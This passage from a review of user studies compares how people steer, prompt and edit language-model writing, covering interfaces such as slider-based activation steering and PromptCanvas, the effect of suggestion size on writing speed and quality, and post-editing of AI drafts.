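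3. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds up to three directions in which the 30 points are most spread out.
4. A second model reads drafts from opposite ends of each direction and names the difference in one or two words, such as "Formality" or "Urgency". This becomes the label of a slider.

When the user moves a slider, the model writes the draft again while the program pushes its internal state in the chosen direction. This is a form of activation steering. At each token $t$, the program replaces the state $h_t$ with

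$$h'_t = h_t + \|h_t\| \sum_k \alpha_k \hat{v}_k$$

Here $\hat{v}_k$ is the direction for slider $k$, with length 1, and $\alpha_k$ is the slider's position, between −1.5 and 1.5. The factor $\|h_t\|$ is the length of the current state and scales the push in proportion, so at a position of 0.5 the push is half as long as the state. The program applies the push at every token it generates, so one slider can change any sentence in the draft.

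If the user wants a property that the program has not found, they can type its name. The program then has the model write with and without that property and uses the difference between the model's internal states as the direction. This option matters because the automatic sliders miss many of the changes people want. In an earlier test of the method, eight people listed 245 style changes they would want across 20 prompts. The two strongest directions for each prompt covered about 44% of these on average, and any two directions could have covered at most 52%.

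In the user study, 16 people revised drafts by Qwen3.5-4B with the sliders and by chat. Four of the five tasks were the same for everyone, including a description of a crowded night market and an urgent message asking colleagues to join a call, and each participant chose the fifth. They worked on each draft until they were satisfied.

| | Sliders | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.22 minutes | 5.72 minutes |
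| Changes or prompts per task (median) | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Effort, from 1 to 7 (median) | 2 | 6 |
| Success, from 1 to 7 (median) | 6 | 6 |
| People who found it took less effort | 14 | 2 |
| People who preferred it overall | 11 | 5 |
| People who felt more in control with it | 9 | 7 |
| People who would choose it for their own writing | 8 | 8 |

Every participant was faster on average with the sliders. They seem to have saved time on deciding what to ask for and how to word it. The computer's speed is unlikely to be the reason, since a change took about 15 seconds to appear, while first drafts took 6 to 19 seconds depending on the task.

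They may also have run out of things to try sooner, because three sliders offer fewer options than open-ended typed instructions. DimSteer also accepts typed instructions, but the researchers told participants to rely on the sliders so that they could measure the sliders' effect separately. Participants decided when a draft was finished, and no independent reader compared the drafts. The equal success ratings suggest that they did not settle for worse results, but people may judge their success by what the available controls allow.

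With only 16 participants, the 11 to 5 split is compatible with either a clear preference for sliders among writers or no preference. At least 13 of the 16 would have had to choose the same interface for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If 70% of all writers preferred the sliders, a study of this size would reach that number only about one time in four.

Participants were also unsure whether a slider changed only what its label described. Their median rating on this question was 4.5 out of 7, not reliably above the neutral midpoint of 4 (p = .074). The method makes such side effects likely. If the more formal of the 30 drafts are also longer, the direction that separates them will mix formality with length, and a "Formality" slider will also lengthen the text. Thirteen of the 16 participants opened a view that highlights changes, and nine kept it open throughout.

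*DimSteer* also reports that people recognised useful changes they would not have thought of. All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted, and 15 said they would not have asked for the same ones in a prompt. One wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable but didn't know how to describe this, and liked a slider called "Dissonance". But many of the labels were ordinary, such as "Formality" and "Directness". Eight other people who saw only the labels said they would have thought of 52% of them.

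Those eight people also saw labels that a chat model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had suggested for the same tasks. They found 84% of Luna's suggestions useful, compared with 81% of DimSteer's, but they would have thought of 68% of Luna's themselves, a higher share than for DimSteer's. A chatbot can evidently suggest useful things to adjust without access to a model's internal state. This comparison did not include working controls, so it is unknown whether sliders with Luna's labels would work as well.

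### Movable controls that rewrite everything

*PromptCanvas* (Amin, Kühle and colleagues, 2025) turns parts of a prompt into widgets that the user can arrange around the text on a large canvas. Each widget has a title and a value. For a new version of "The Three Little Pigs", a widget titled "Three Pigs' Names" might have three rhyming names as its value. Users can create widgets themselves, request them with a prompt or accept the program's suggestions. Each widget can also offer alternative values.

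When the user clicks a button to apply the widgets, the program sends GPT-4o the full text and a list of every title and value on the canvas. It asks the model to apply them while preserving the meaning, and the model rewrites the whole text. The widgets together work as a global instruction, even though each seems to control one part of the story, and the software does not lock any of the text.

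Eighteen people wrote an email or letter in five minutes and a short story in ten, once with PromptCanvas and once in a chat window with the same model. They rated PromptCanvas at 82 and the chat at 62 on the Creativity Support Index, a questionnaire about things like enjoyment, exploration and whether the results were worth the effort. They also found PromptCanvas less mentally demanding and less frustrating, and 89% preferred it. Ten of them later used a revised version for two weeks and rated it at 80, without a chat for comparison.

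Participants sent an average of 4.0 prompts with PromptCanvas and 11.1 in the chat. With PromptCanvas they also created an average of 8 widgets for the email and 13.5 for the story, so they did not necessarily do less work. The time for each task was fixed, so the study could not show which interface was faster. In the interviews after the two weeks, one participant said that widgets took a bit more time and were unnecessary for short replies.

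### Whose judgement the results rest on

| System | Participants | Model | Compared times? | Who judged the texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectGPT | 12 | gpt-3.5-turbo | Yes | Participants |
| Textoshop | 12 | GPT-4o | No | Participants |
| Malleable Prompting | 12 | Qwen3-8B | No | Raters who did not know the interface |
| DimSteer | 16 | Qwen3.5-4B | Yes | Participants |
| PromptCanvas | 18 | GPT-4o | No | Participants |

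Even the two studies that measured time relied on participants' judgement, because a task normally ended when the participant decided it was done. This is a minor problem in the DirectGPT study, where the tasks had definite goals, such as replacing five particular words, and a participant who stopped early would probably have known it. The DimSteer study set no goal, so a shorter time means only that participants were satisfied sooner.

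Participants could probably also guess which interface the researchers had built, and people tend to judge a new tool generously when its makers are asking. This could raise ratings of usability or creativity, but it is less likely to halve the time people need to replace five words.

Using the same model for both interfaces makes the comparison fair, but none of the studies tested whether a small model with sliders is better than a strong one without. Malleable Prompting and DimSteer need access to a model's token probabilities or internal state, so both ran on small open models. A writer who wanted their sliders today would have to give up a much stronger chatbot. DirectGPT, Textoshop and PromptCanvas avoid this problem because they only send prompts, which any chatbot can accept.

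The studies also mostly tested local controls and chat prompting separately, though people might want to combine them. Several DimSteer participants asked for sliders and typed prompts together. In the last part of the Malleable Prompting study, people could write prompts, use widgets and edit the text by hand, but they used no other interface for comparison. Only the small study by Choi and colleagues, described earlier, compared such a combination with its parts.

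### Feeling in control and having control

People can feel in control of a text without having much influence over it. One participant in the PromptCanvas study liked changing a widget because "it only changed that part of the text". That may have been true, but the model had rewritten the whole story, and Amin and colleagues did not compare the versions. Another participant found it helpful to put the widget for a company's address next to the address in the letter. The program does not use the widgets' positions, so arranging them has no effect on what the model writes, though it may help a writer to think.

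With Malleable Prompting, participants rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7, compared with 4.08 for chat. Their texts met 90% of the criteria, compared with 83% for chat. The two scales measure different things, so the gaps are not directly comparable, but someone who saw only the control ratings would expect a much larger improvement in the texts.

People reported far less effort with DimSteer but disagreed about whether it gave them more control. One participant who preferred the chat valued "the freedom to explain what exactly I want". In control theory terms, this person cared about the size of the reachable set, meaning the range of texts a user can produce, which is smaller with a few sliders than with an open prompt. Those who felt more in control with the sliders may have meant something different by control, such as being able to make a small change without explaining it.

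A direct measurement would set a goal, save each version and count both the changes the user asked for and any others, as the steerability measure does for models on their own. The DirectGPT study set definite goals and logged what people did, so a program could have checked whether the five words had changed and the others had not. Instead, Masson and colleagues asked participants how close they had come to the goal. This probably favoured the chat, because one participant said that checking its output for unwanted changes was "basically impossible", and anyone who missed such changes would have rated the result too highly. DirectGPT's advantage in accuracy may therefore have been larger than the ratings show.

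## Writing experiments: quality and speed at different sizes of suggestion

Most of the editors in the laboratory studies helped people revise existing text, and DirectGPT and DimSteer both cut the time this took. A model can also supply new text while a person is writing, and the designer then has to choose whether it offers a few words, a sentence, a paragraph or a whole draft at once. Two experiments that compared sizes directly found that people wrote better and faster with larger suggestions, even though shorter ones let the writer change direction more often.

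### The next sentence or the next paragraph

Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, recruited 131 people through the health system of a large American university and asked them to write three argumentative essays of at least 250 words each. Everyone wrote one essay without help, one with suggestions for the next sentence and one with suggestions for the next paragraph. Facilitators watched by video to make sure nobody used another tool. The suggestions came from GPT-3, which is older than ChatGPT. When a writer pressed Tab, the program offered up to five continuations, each of at most 30 tokens for a sentence or 150 for a paragraph. The writer could insert one and edit it, or dismiss them all.

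Two independent raters scored the essays for quality. The table shows the average differences from writing without help, adjusted for whether the essay came first, second or third.

| | Next sentence | Next paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (scale of 1–7) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Words per unit of time | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.07 |
| Writer's satisfaction (1–20) | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| Writer's sense of ownership (1–20) | −3.66 | −5.65 |

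Dhillon and colleagues call this pattern U-shaped because results get worse with shorter suggestions and better with longer ones. With paragraph suggestions, people wrote about a fifth faster than the baseline rate of 0.34 words per unit of time (the paper does not state the unit). Both effects on quality are small for a seven-point scale. The loss with sentence suggestions is also uncertain, as the data are compatible with anything from 0.04 to 0.54 points. The abstract mentions only that sentence suggestions brought no significant improvement, which understates the measured decline.

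Most of the average gain from paragraph suggestions came from the third of participants who did not write regularly. Their essays improved by 0.53 points, while those of regular writers improved by 0.07. Essays by people who had never used writing technology improved by 0.55 points with paragraph suggestions. With sentence suggestions, regular writers' essays scored 0.33 points lower. Only about seven participants were professional writers, too few to show whether either kind of suggestion helped or harmed them.

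Dhillon and colleagues suspect that sentence suggestions make essays worse because writers lose their train of thought when they keep switching between composing and judging isolated sentences, whereas a suggested paragraph already contains a small plan. But the writers did not report significantly more mental effort with either kind of suggestion, so this remains a conjecture.

The order of the tasks may also have favoured paragraph suggestions. The experiment used three orders, and 78 of the 131 participants had practised with sentence suggestions just before they received paragraph suggestions. Anyone who did not begin with the unaided essay wrote it immediately after using paragraph suggestions, when they may have been less willing to do all the work themselves. The adjustment for position does not remove either effect. Dhillon and colleagues found that quality was 0.52 points higher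 after a task with sentence suggestions, and they interpret this as learning. But every essay written right after such a task was written with paragraph suggestions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of the paragraph suggestions.

### Sentences or a full draft

An earlier experiment avoided this problem by giving each person at most one kind of help. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to play a legislator's staff and answer three letters from the public. Forty people wrote without help, forty could type "@" to get a menu of five sentences, and forty could click a button for a full draft. The suggestions came from a version of GPT-3. Afterwards, 1,000 other people rated how helpful and reasonable the replies were.

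| | No help | Sentences | Full draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for three replies (minutes) | 16.40 | 15.77 | 8.53 |
| Average length of a reply (words) | 116 | 91 | 88 |
| Share of the final text that came from the model | 0% | 51% | 76% |
| Helpfulness, rated by readers (0–1) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

A full draft roughly halved the time it took to write a reply. Only part of the saving came from shorter replies. Dividing words by minutes gives about 21 words a minute without help, 17 with suggested sentences and 31 with a draft. Readers rated the replies based on a draft as the most helpful. They gave GPT-3's unedited drafts an average of 0.62, so the writers seem to have improved the drafts, even though they accepted 26% of them unchanged.

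Besides being short, the sentence suggestions were handicapped by missing context. To continue a reply, the model received only the last 30 tokens before the cursor, whereas for a full draft it received the whole letter. A current model would receive both the letter and the unfinished reply, so its sentences would probably fit better. Missing context cannot explain the result of Dhillon and colleagues, whose program sent the model the essay question and everything the participant had written.

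### Where the time goes

Fu and colleagues also measured how long people spent choosing sentences. Excluding that time, the average time for the three replies falls from 15.77 minutes to 11.93. Participants requested about 20 menus each, so they spent roughly 12 seconds on each menu. They used half of the menus they requested.

A simple account shows why this can cancel the benefit. A suggestion costs time in four ways: waiting for it, reading it, deciding whether to use it and correcting it. It saves the time that the writer would have needed to compose the words they keep. The average number of seconds saved per suggested word is

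$$S = s(c-k) - r - \frac{w+d}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words in a suggestion, $s$ is the share of suggested words that the writer keeps, and $c$ is the time needed to compose a word. Correcting a kept word takes $k$ seconds on average and reading a word takes $r$. The writer spends time waiting ($w$) and deciding ($d$) once per suggestion, so longer suggestions spread that time over more words.

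The following numbers are illustrative. A person writing a 120-word passage composes at two seconds per word. Each suggestion takes two seconds to arrive and six to decide on. Reading takes a quarter of a second per word, and correcting takes half a second per word kept. The model can offer either eight 15-word sentences or a single paragraph. The table gives the time in seconds.

| | No help | Sentences, half kept | Paragraph, half kept | Sentences, 80% kept | Paragraph, 20% kept |
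|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 16 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Reading | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Deciding | 0 | 48 | 6 | 48 | 6 |
| Correcting | 0 | 30 | 30 | 48 | 12 |
| Composing the rest | 240 | 120 | 120 | 48 | 192 |
| **Total** | **240** | **244** | **188** | **190** | **242** |

If the writer keeps half of what the model suggests, sentences suggested one at a time take slightly more time than they save, while a whole paragraph saves 52 seconds. Deciding whether to keep a paragraph may well take longer than six seconds, but it would have to take almost a minute to cancel the saving. However, the paragraph's advantage depends on it being as usable as the sentences. If the writer keeps 80% of the sentences but only 20% of the paragraph, the sentences save 50 seconds and the paragraph saves nothing.

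With these numbers, a suggestion must be longer than 16 words to save time if the writer keeps half of its words. If the writer keeps 80%, about nine words are enough. At 20%, the suggestion must be longer than 160 words, and below a sixth, no length is enough. A faster writer, who composes at one second per word, would not save time at any length by keeping half. The slower writer would not save time either if they read all five options in a menu in full and kept half the words of one.

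This account covers time but not quality. A writer who accepts a false sentence without checking it appears to save more time than one who finds and corrects the error. The account also depends on writers composing at a steady pace, but a writer who is stuck may need minutes for the next sentence. Even a suggestion that this writer deletes may save time by giving them an idea.

### From writing to correcting

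When a model keeps adding text without being asked, the writer's main task becomes correcting it. In *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (Lehmann, Markert and colleagues, 2022), 18 people wrote birthday greetings and short holiday stories on their phones. With one tool, they could pick from three suggested phrases of 8 to 12 words. With the other, the model added a word per second until the user stopped it, and the user then deleted or changed whatever was wrong. Everyone used both tools and also wrote without AI.

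| Average per text | No AI | List of phrases | Continuous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, without waiting for the model (seconds) | 146 | 189 | 212 |
| Length (characters) | 260 | 340 | 338 |
| Words per minute | 25.4 | 27.6 | 23.0 |
| Keystrokes | 325 | 171 | 341 |
| Backspaces among these | 46 | 40 | 188 |
| Feeling of being the author (median, 1–5) | 5 | 4 | 3 |

With continuous text, more than half of people's keystrokes were deletions, compared with 14% when they wrote without AI. People using continuous text typed slightly more than they would have by themselves, and felt less like the author. The model was GPT-2, which often continued the story in ways the user did not want. A better model would need less correction, but without information about someone's holiday, its account of that holiday would still be guesswork.

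The list of phrases nearly halved the keystrokes, but people took longer over each text. They also wrote more, and the small differences in words per minute may be due to chance. The automated tests of SteerWrite counted fewer keystrokes as a saving, but here they did not save time. The times in the table also exclude waiting. An assisted text needed about 14 generations of roughly three seconds each, which could add more than 40 seconds for a user who did nothing in the meantime. Current models respond faster, so waiting time has probably shrunk more than the time spent reading and deciding.

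### Guiding, choosing and editing headlines

When a text is very short, a suggestion can be the whole text. Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues studied this case with news headlines in *Harnessing the Power of LLMs* (2023). They recruited 40 people with experience in journalism, editing or writing and divided them into four groups of ten. Each person produced headlines for the same 20 articles. One group worked without AI, and another chose from three headlines written by GPT-3.5. The third group picked keywords for the model to emphasize before choosing a headline. The last group did the same and could also edit the result.

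Twenty experienced reviewers then ranked six headlines for each article: one from each group, the published headline and one the model wrote without human input. They considered taste, attractiveness, clarity and truth.

| How the headline was written | Average rank (1 = best, 6 = worst) |
|---|---|
| Published with the article | 3.2 |
| Model alone | 3.2 |
| Guiding and choosing | 3.4 |
| Guiding, choosing and editing | 3.4 |
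| Choosing only | 3.7 |
| Written without AI | 3.8 |

Guiding and choosing gave the most benefit for the least effort of the four groups. Its headlines ranked significantly above those from choosing alone and those written without AI, and people produced them faster than people in either group that typed their own words. So a small amount of control before the model wrote helped. The keywords were also easy to use because the program found them in the article and people only had to click on them.

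Editing took extra time without improving the average rank. People edited 8.5 of their 20 headlines on average, mostly in small ways. One person changed "ruining the environment" to "contributing to climate change". A reviewer might not rank the new version as more attractive, but it makes a more careful claim, which a newspaper might consider worth the time. Ding and colleagues did not count errors separately, so their rankings cannot show whether editing made the headlines more accurate.

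The model alone did at least as well as any group. Its headlines scored significantly higher than those that people had merely chosen, which is odd because the same model wrote both sets. Its lead over guided headlines was not significant. The reviewers saw only 20 headlines by the model alone, one per article, so a few good ones could have raised its average. Still, these results don't suggest that choosing from three drafts is better than taking the first. The articles contained everything a headline needed, whereas the request for the office manager's email left out the delivery date.

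### Suggestions that arrive without a request

Small suggestions may take less effort to use if writers don't have to ask for them and can ignore them by typing on. In the user study of *MindCopilot*, 30 people wrote with four versions of an editor that ran on GPT-5.1. In one version, the model responded only to requests, while in the other three it offered short continuations without being asked.

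| When the model helped | Time (minutes) | Switches between windows | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | 46.4 | 15.8 | – |
| Unasked, using the nearby text | 32.9 | 8.5 | 18.6% |
| Unasked, also using the writer's earlier responses | 31.1 | 8.9 | 21.6% |
| Unasked, also adapting when and how it helped | 31.3 | 8.2 | 27.9% |

People rejected more than 70% of the unrequested suggestions but still finished about 30% sooner than when they had to ask for suggestions. They also switched windows about half as often, which suggests that composing requests and fetching the answers took more time than ignoring poor suggestions. The study varied whether people had to ask for suggestions, not the size of the suggestions, so it does not contradict the finding that paragraphs work better than sentences when people request both. It also had no condition in which people wrote without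 AI.

The same paper includes a simulation with 60 articles, in which a program estimated whether a writer would accept the model's continuations. Acceptance rose towards the end of an article, when there was more text to indicate what the author intended. With GPT-5.1 and a record of earlier responses, the acceptance rate was 14% for creative writing and 24% for scientific writing. Because the share of words kept varies with genre and position in the text, a suggestion length that saves time at the end of a report may waste it at the start of a story.

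Inline suggestions can also be distracting. Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, had 401 people write about things or people they were grateful for. Half saw suggested words after pausing for about a second. The others saw a question to think about, either on request or after 20 seconds without typing. People found the suggested words more usable, but the words sometimes interrupted their writing. Those who accepted more of them felt less in control of the text. This is a correlation, and people who felt less involved from the start may have accepted more suggestions.

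### Full replies that took longer

Long suggestions do not always save time. Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, tested a tool that helps people answer hateful comments online. Ten people each chose three comments and answered them first without help, then with the tool, which offered three complete replies they could edit.

Nine of the ten participants took longer with the tool, and the average time per reply rose from 2.52 to 3.88 minutes, even though they had already answered each comment once and practice should have made them faster. Before the tool wrote anything, they had to enter their own ideas and choose a role, a style and a length. They then had three replies to read and compare. The researchers did not time these steps separately, but even short steps add proportionally a lot to a text that takes two and a half minutes to write, and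 would matter much less for a five-page report.

In *COWRITER*, Amar, Lieber and colleagues (2026) tested a system that leads the writer through setting a goal, brainstorming, outlining, drafting and reviewing, and that asks questions and proposes small changes at each stage. Fourteen graduate students used it to write a blog post of 750 to 1,000 words based on research papers, and wrote another in an ordinary chat window beside a shared document. Both setups used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

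With the guided system, the document went through 13 revisions on average, compared with 9 with the chat, and each revision added or deleted 38% fewer characters. The model sent more messages (25 against 16) but wrote 27% fewer words in total. The smaller steps did not noticeably slow people down. Sessions lasted 62 minutes on average, compared with 68 with the chat, though with 14 people that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also planned sessions of up to 75 minutes, which limited how far the times could differ.

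Eleven of the 14 participants preferred the guided system for future writing. But that system also had a separate reviewing program, a progress log and citations to exact passages, so the preference may have little to do with the size of the changes. Writers who work through an outline first have also done the planning that, Dhillon and colleagues suspect, sentence suggestions disrupt.

### Older evidence from translators

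Research on interactive translation, in which the program updates its suggestions as the translator types, began long before ChatGPT. *TranSmart* (2021), which presents one such system, cites work from 1997. The usual alternative is post-editing, in which the translator corrects a finished machine translation. The studies below used specialized translation systems and are now mainly of historical interest.

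*Synslator* (2023) compared the two methods over three weeks with ten translators, who had eight years' experience of translating between Chinese and English in information technology. They translated 213,976 words in all and worked 13% more efficiently with the interactive functions. In a smaller test with nine people, *IntelliCAT* (2021) reports an average of 1,179 seconds for translating a text from scratch, 688 for post-editing, and 556 for post-editing with extra help, which included suggested wordings and marks on passages that were probably wrong. Most of the time saved came from having a full draft, and the extra help cut post-editing time by 19%.

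Small suggestions probably work better in translation because the original text already determines what to say, and the translator can check each suggested phrase against it. In the time account, this means the translator spends less time deciding and keeps a larger share of the suggested words. An essay writer has no original to check against, so the 13% may not carry over to essays. Both experiments also added small suggestions to machine translation and did not test them as a replacement for a full draft.

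### Readers, writers and models as judges

Raters and writers can disagree about whether suggestions improve a text. In Dhillon and colleagues' experiment, raters gave higher scores to essays written with paragraph suggestions, but the writers were less satisfied with those essays and felt much less ownership of them. *Reactive Writers* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier research as showing that autocomplete suggestions can improve quality and productivity but may reduce writers' satisfaction. Dhillon and colleagues found this pattern with paragraph suggestions, whereas sentence suggestions reduced satisfaction without improving quality or speed.

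| Study | Judged by readers | Judged by the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Dhillon and colleagues | Better with paragraphs, worse with sentences | Less satisfied with both |
| Fu and colleagues | Most helpful with full drafts | More satisfied with drafts, but felt less like the author |
| Ding and colleagues | Better with guiding and choosing than without AI | No clear difference in control or difficulty |
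| Lehmann and colleagues | – | Most satisfied without AI |
| Amar and colleagues | More fluent and interesting with guidance | More willing to publish under their own name |
| Schmidt and Koch | Higher on all five measures | Willingness to post rose for four, fell for two |

Larger suggestions tend to weaken the writer's sense of authorship, but the results for satisfaction are less consistent, and the studies used different tasks. Fu and colleagues asked people to answer strangers' letters on behalf of a politician, so few of them probably cared much whether the replies sounded like them. Dhillon and colleagues asked people to write arguments on topics they may have had opinions about. Long suggestions may also affect content. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote texts that resembled the model's output more closely when it gave them a full answer than when it gave them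 a partial suggestion. But the full answers came in an analytical task and the partial suggestions in a creative one, so the difference may be due to the task.

Readers' judgements have weaknesses too. In the counterspeech study, other participants rated the assisted replies higher for empathy (3.98 against 3.11 out of 5) and slightly higher for relevance, specificity, persuasiveness and lack of toxicity. However, their agreement with each other was barely above chance, and slightly below it on some measures. Every assisted reply was also the writer's second reply to the same comment, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

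Models are cheaper judges than people, and Amar and colleagues used both. Five human raters preferred the guided texts for fluency and interest, and models showed similar preferences, including for storytelling and personal experience. This agreement is encouraging, but predicting whether a particular writer would want a particular suggestion is harder than judging the general quality of finished texts. For the simulation in *MindCopilot*, models worked through a checklist to predict whether experts would accept a continuation. GPT-5.1's predictions matched the experts' decisions 81% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The match rate may therefore be high mainly because one answer was much more common than the other.

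The researchers had instructed the model to be empathetic, even when this conflicted with users' requests. Readers scored the resulting counterspeech favorably, but several of the people who wrote it found the replies generic, and some had wanted to express anger or disagree directly. One writer said "I do not like these textbook phrases" about suggestions that began by expressing understanding for the author of a hateful comment.

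## Post-editing studies: what human editors fix and what they leave

People who edit a model's draft by hand can change anything in it, and post-editing studies record how much they do change. The editors in these studies usually improved the draft but left much of its style and some of its errors in place.

### Making a draft sound like its author

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can edit a model's draft into their own style. They recruited 100 people online to write personal texts, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. Each participant wrote two texts alone and edited a model's drafts of four others, spending at least two minutes on each. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the drafts from a list of details the participant supplied. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed results from the 81 people who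 finished the study and edited at least one draft.

To measure style, Baumler and colleagues used LUAR, an embedding model trained on texts by known authors to give texts by the same person similar lists of numbers, even when the topics differ. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. They checked the measure by taking one unassisted text and using LUAR to look for the same person's other text among 81 candidates. LUAR ranked the right one first in 45% of cases, compared with about 1% for guessing, and did better than the five other models they tried.

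The table shows the estimated similarities for tasks where participants gave personal style the highest importance rating. They gave it that rating for 79% of the drafts.

| Similarity to | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's own unassisted texts | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Texts written by the model | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Across all the drafts, editing moved the text moderately towards the writer's own style (g = 0.55, where g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). But the edited texts were much closer to the model's writing than to the writer's own (g = −1.43). They also resembled other people's edited texts more than they resembled their own author's unassisted writing. The analysis did not include people who never edited a draft, so the average user may change even less.

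Many of the edits were small and personal. People changed "cozy" to "comfortable", switched to British spelling or added religious language to a eulogy. The edited texts also had five times as many contractions as the drafts. Other features of the model's style mostly survived. Participants removed only 23% of the 254 em dashes in the drafts, although many people now associate them with AI. The words "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" were common in the drafts and almost absent from what people wrote alone, yet participants removed each only twice.

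The writers rated their edited texts and the texts they had written alone as about equally representative of their style (g = 0.01), and 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit a draft than write alone the next time style mattered. Their ratings of the edited texts correlated only weakly with LUAR's measurements (r = 0.24).

This could mean that people overlook traces of the model's style, or that LUAR measures things they don't care about. One participant added two lines that contained the typo "anotjer" and had no spaces after the commas, a habit that also appeared in this person's unassisted writing. The lines raised the text's similarity to that writing from 0.57 to 0.80, but only to 0.70 when the typing was corrected. Careless typing therefore counts as part of a person's style under this measure. That may be right for identifying an author, but people don't want to preserve careless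 typing in their wedding vows.

The comparison behind the figure of −1.43 is also a strict test. The model's texts are all much alike, but one person's apology and wedding vows can differ a great deal, so even a new unassisted text would not match its author's other texts perfectly. A fairer target would be the similarity between two unassisted texts by the same person. This objection does not affect the finding that the edited texts were more alike than the unassisted ones, which also held under a second style model.

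Participants probably left some of the model's style in on purpose. When they rated personal style as slightly less important, their edits moved the text away from the model's style only about half as far. The study did not include readers, so it cannot show whether a friend who received the apology would notice that a model had drafted it.

### What professional writers change

People with training in creative writing edit more heavily. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), 18 such writers edited 1,057 paragraphs of fiction, essays, advice, and food and travel writing, averaging about 200 words each. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B had generated the paragraphs with instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language. The writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph, and labelled each with the fault it corrected.

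| Fault | Share of edits | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward wording | 28% | A badly chosen or needlessly vague word, as in "seemed to hover" for "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | Sentences that run on or do not connect |
| Unnecessary exposition | 18% | Stating what the reader can already infer |
| Cliché | 17% | Phrases worn out by overuse |
| Lack of detail, purple prose or inconsistent tense | 17% together | Generalities, overblown description or unexplained shifts in time |

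The shares were similar for all three models, and the writers rated the models about equally without knowing which one had produced each paragraph. About three quarters of the edits replaced words with others, 18% mainly deleted text and 8% mainly added it. Additions often need something the model did not have. One writer replaced a vague phrase about "unsaid words" with the fact that a character had not told the others her boyfriend was black. A model could have invented that detail, but someone has to decide that the story is about it.

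Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether the edits helped by having 12 of the writers rank three versions of a paragraph without knowing their origin: the model's original, a writer's edit, and an automatic edit, in which a model found faults and rewrote them using examples of the writers' work. The writer's edit came first in 65% of 600 rankings, with an average rank of about 1.5, compared with 2.0 for the automatic edit and 2.5 for the original. The judges never ranked paragraphs they had edited, but they had used the same list of faults in their own editing and probably shared the editors' taste. Ordinary readers might have weaker or different preferences.

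In half of the comparisons, the model rewrote passages that a writer had marked as faulty, and in the other half it had to find them itself. The average rank was 1.99 in both cases. Knowing where the faults were did not help the model much, so it seems to have been worse at rewriting passages than at finding the faulty ones.

The study also shows that the amount of editing depends on the editor. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3. Where a paragraph described numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", one writer shortened the phrase to "The numbers stared back", another replaced it with a new image, and the third deleted it. Paragraphs that the writers scored higher for quality generally got fewer edits, with an average of 10.2 for those scored 2 out of 10 and 2.4 for those scored 10. But the writers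 gave these scores after editing, so they may have scored some paragraphs higher because they had found little to change.

### Fewer edits: a better draft or a less careful editor

Companies that sell writing tools could easily count how often users change a draft and present a falling number as progress. But the number can fall for two different reasons, as these invented figures show.

| | Faults in the draft | Share the editor notices | Corrections | Faults left |
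|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor draft, careful editor | 20 | 75% | 15 | 5 |
| Good draft, careful editor | 4 | 75% | 3 | 1 |
| Poor draft, careless editor | 20 | 15% | 3 | 17 |

Someone who sees only the corrections cannot tell the last two rows apart, although one text ends up with one fault and the other with 17.

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studies audio description, the narration that tells blind people what is happening in a video. It gives enough information about the drafts to partly separate the two explanations. Thirty beginners each described five videos of about two minutes, one from scratch and four by editing AI drafts. Two of the drafts came from the bare prompt "describe the scene", and the other two came from a system that followed professional guidelines, took the dialogue into account and shortened descriptions to fit the pauses.

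| Average per session | Simple drafts (57 sessions) | Guided drafts (55 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions deleted | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| Descriptions reworded | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Descriptions added | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Start times changed | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Time taken | 31 minutes | 14 minutes |

The guided drafts were clearly better. A professional describer who reviewed samples thought that most of the guided descriptions were useful and could be corrected in place, but that the simple draft for a neuroscience lesson would probably have to be deleted and started again. That draft split the lesson into 63 descriptions, compared with 12 in the guided one, and accounted for 64% of all deletions from simple drafts. Most of the deleted descriptions repeated what another description already covered. The fall from 11.3 deletions to 1.1 therefore reflects reduced repetition more than it reflects accuracy.

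Participants made few changes to the guided drafts, but the drafts still contained errors. The draft for an origami video told viewers to turn the paper 45 degrees, when the video showed a turn of 90 degrees. Only one of 13 editors corrected it. The draft for the neuroscience lesson described a circle around the centre of the neuron, when the video showed it around a different part. Two of 15 editors revised that description. Correcting either error meant changing only a few words, so editors who left an error in probably did so because they hadn't noticed it, not to save typing.

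Both the guided and the simple draft describing a cooking video left out a prominent on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Of the 16 people who described the video from scratch, 14 included it. Five of the eight who edited the guided draft added it, compared with one of the six who edited the simple draft. These groups are tiny, and the difference between the two drafts could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a better draft does not necessarily make people less careful, because it can leave them more attention for what is missing. But people working from either draft included the instruction less often than those who had to watch the video and decide for themselves what mattered.

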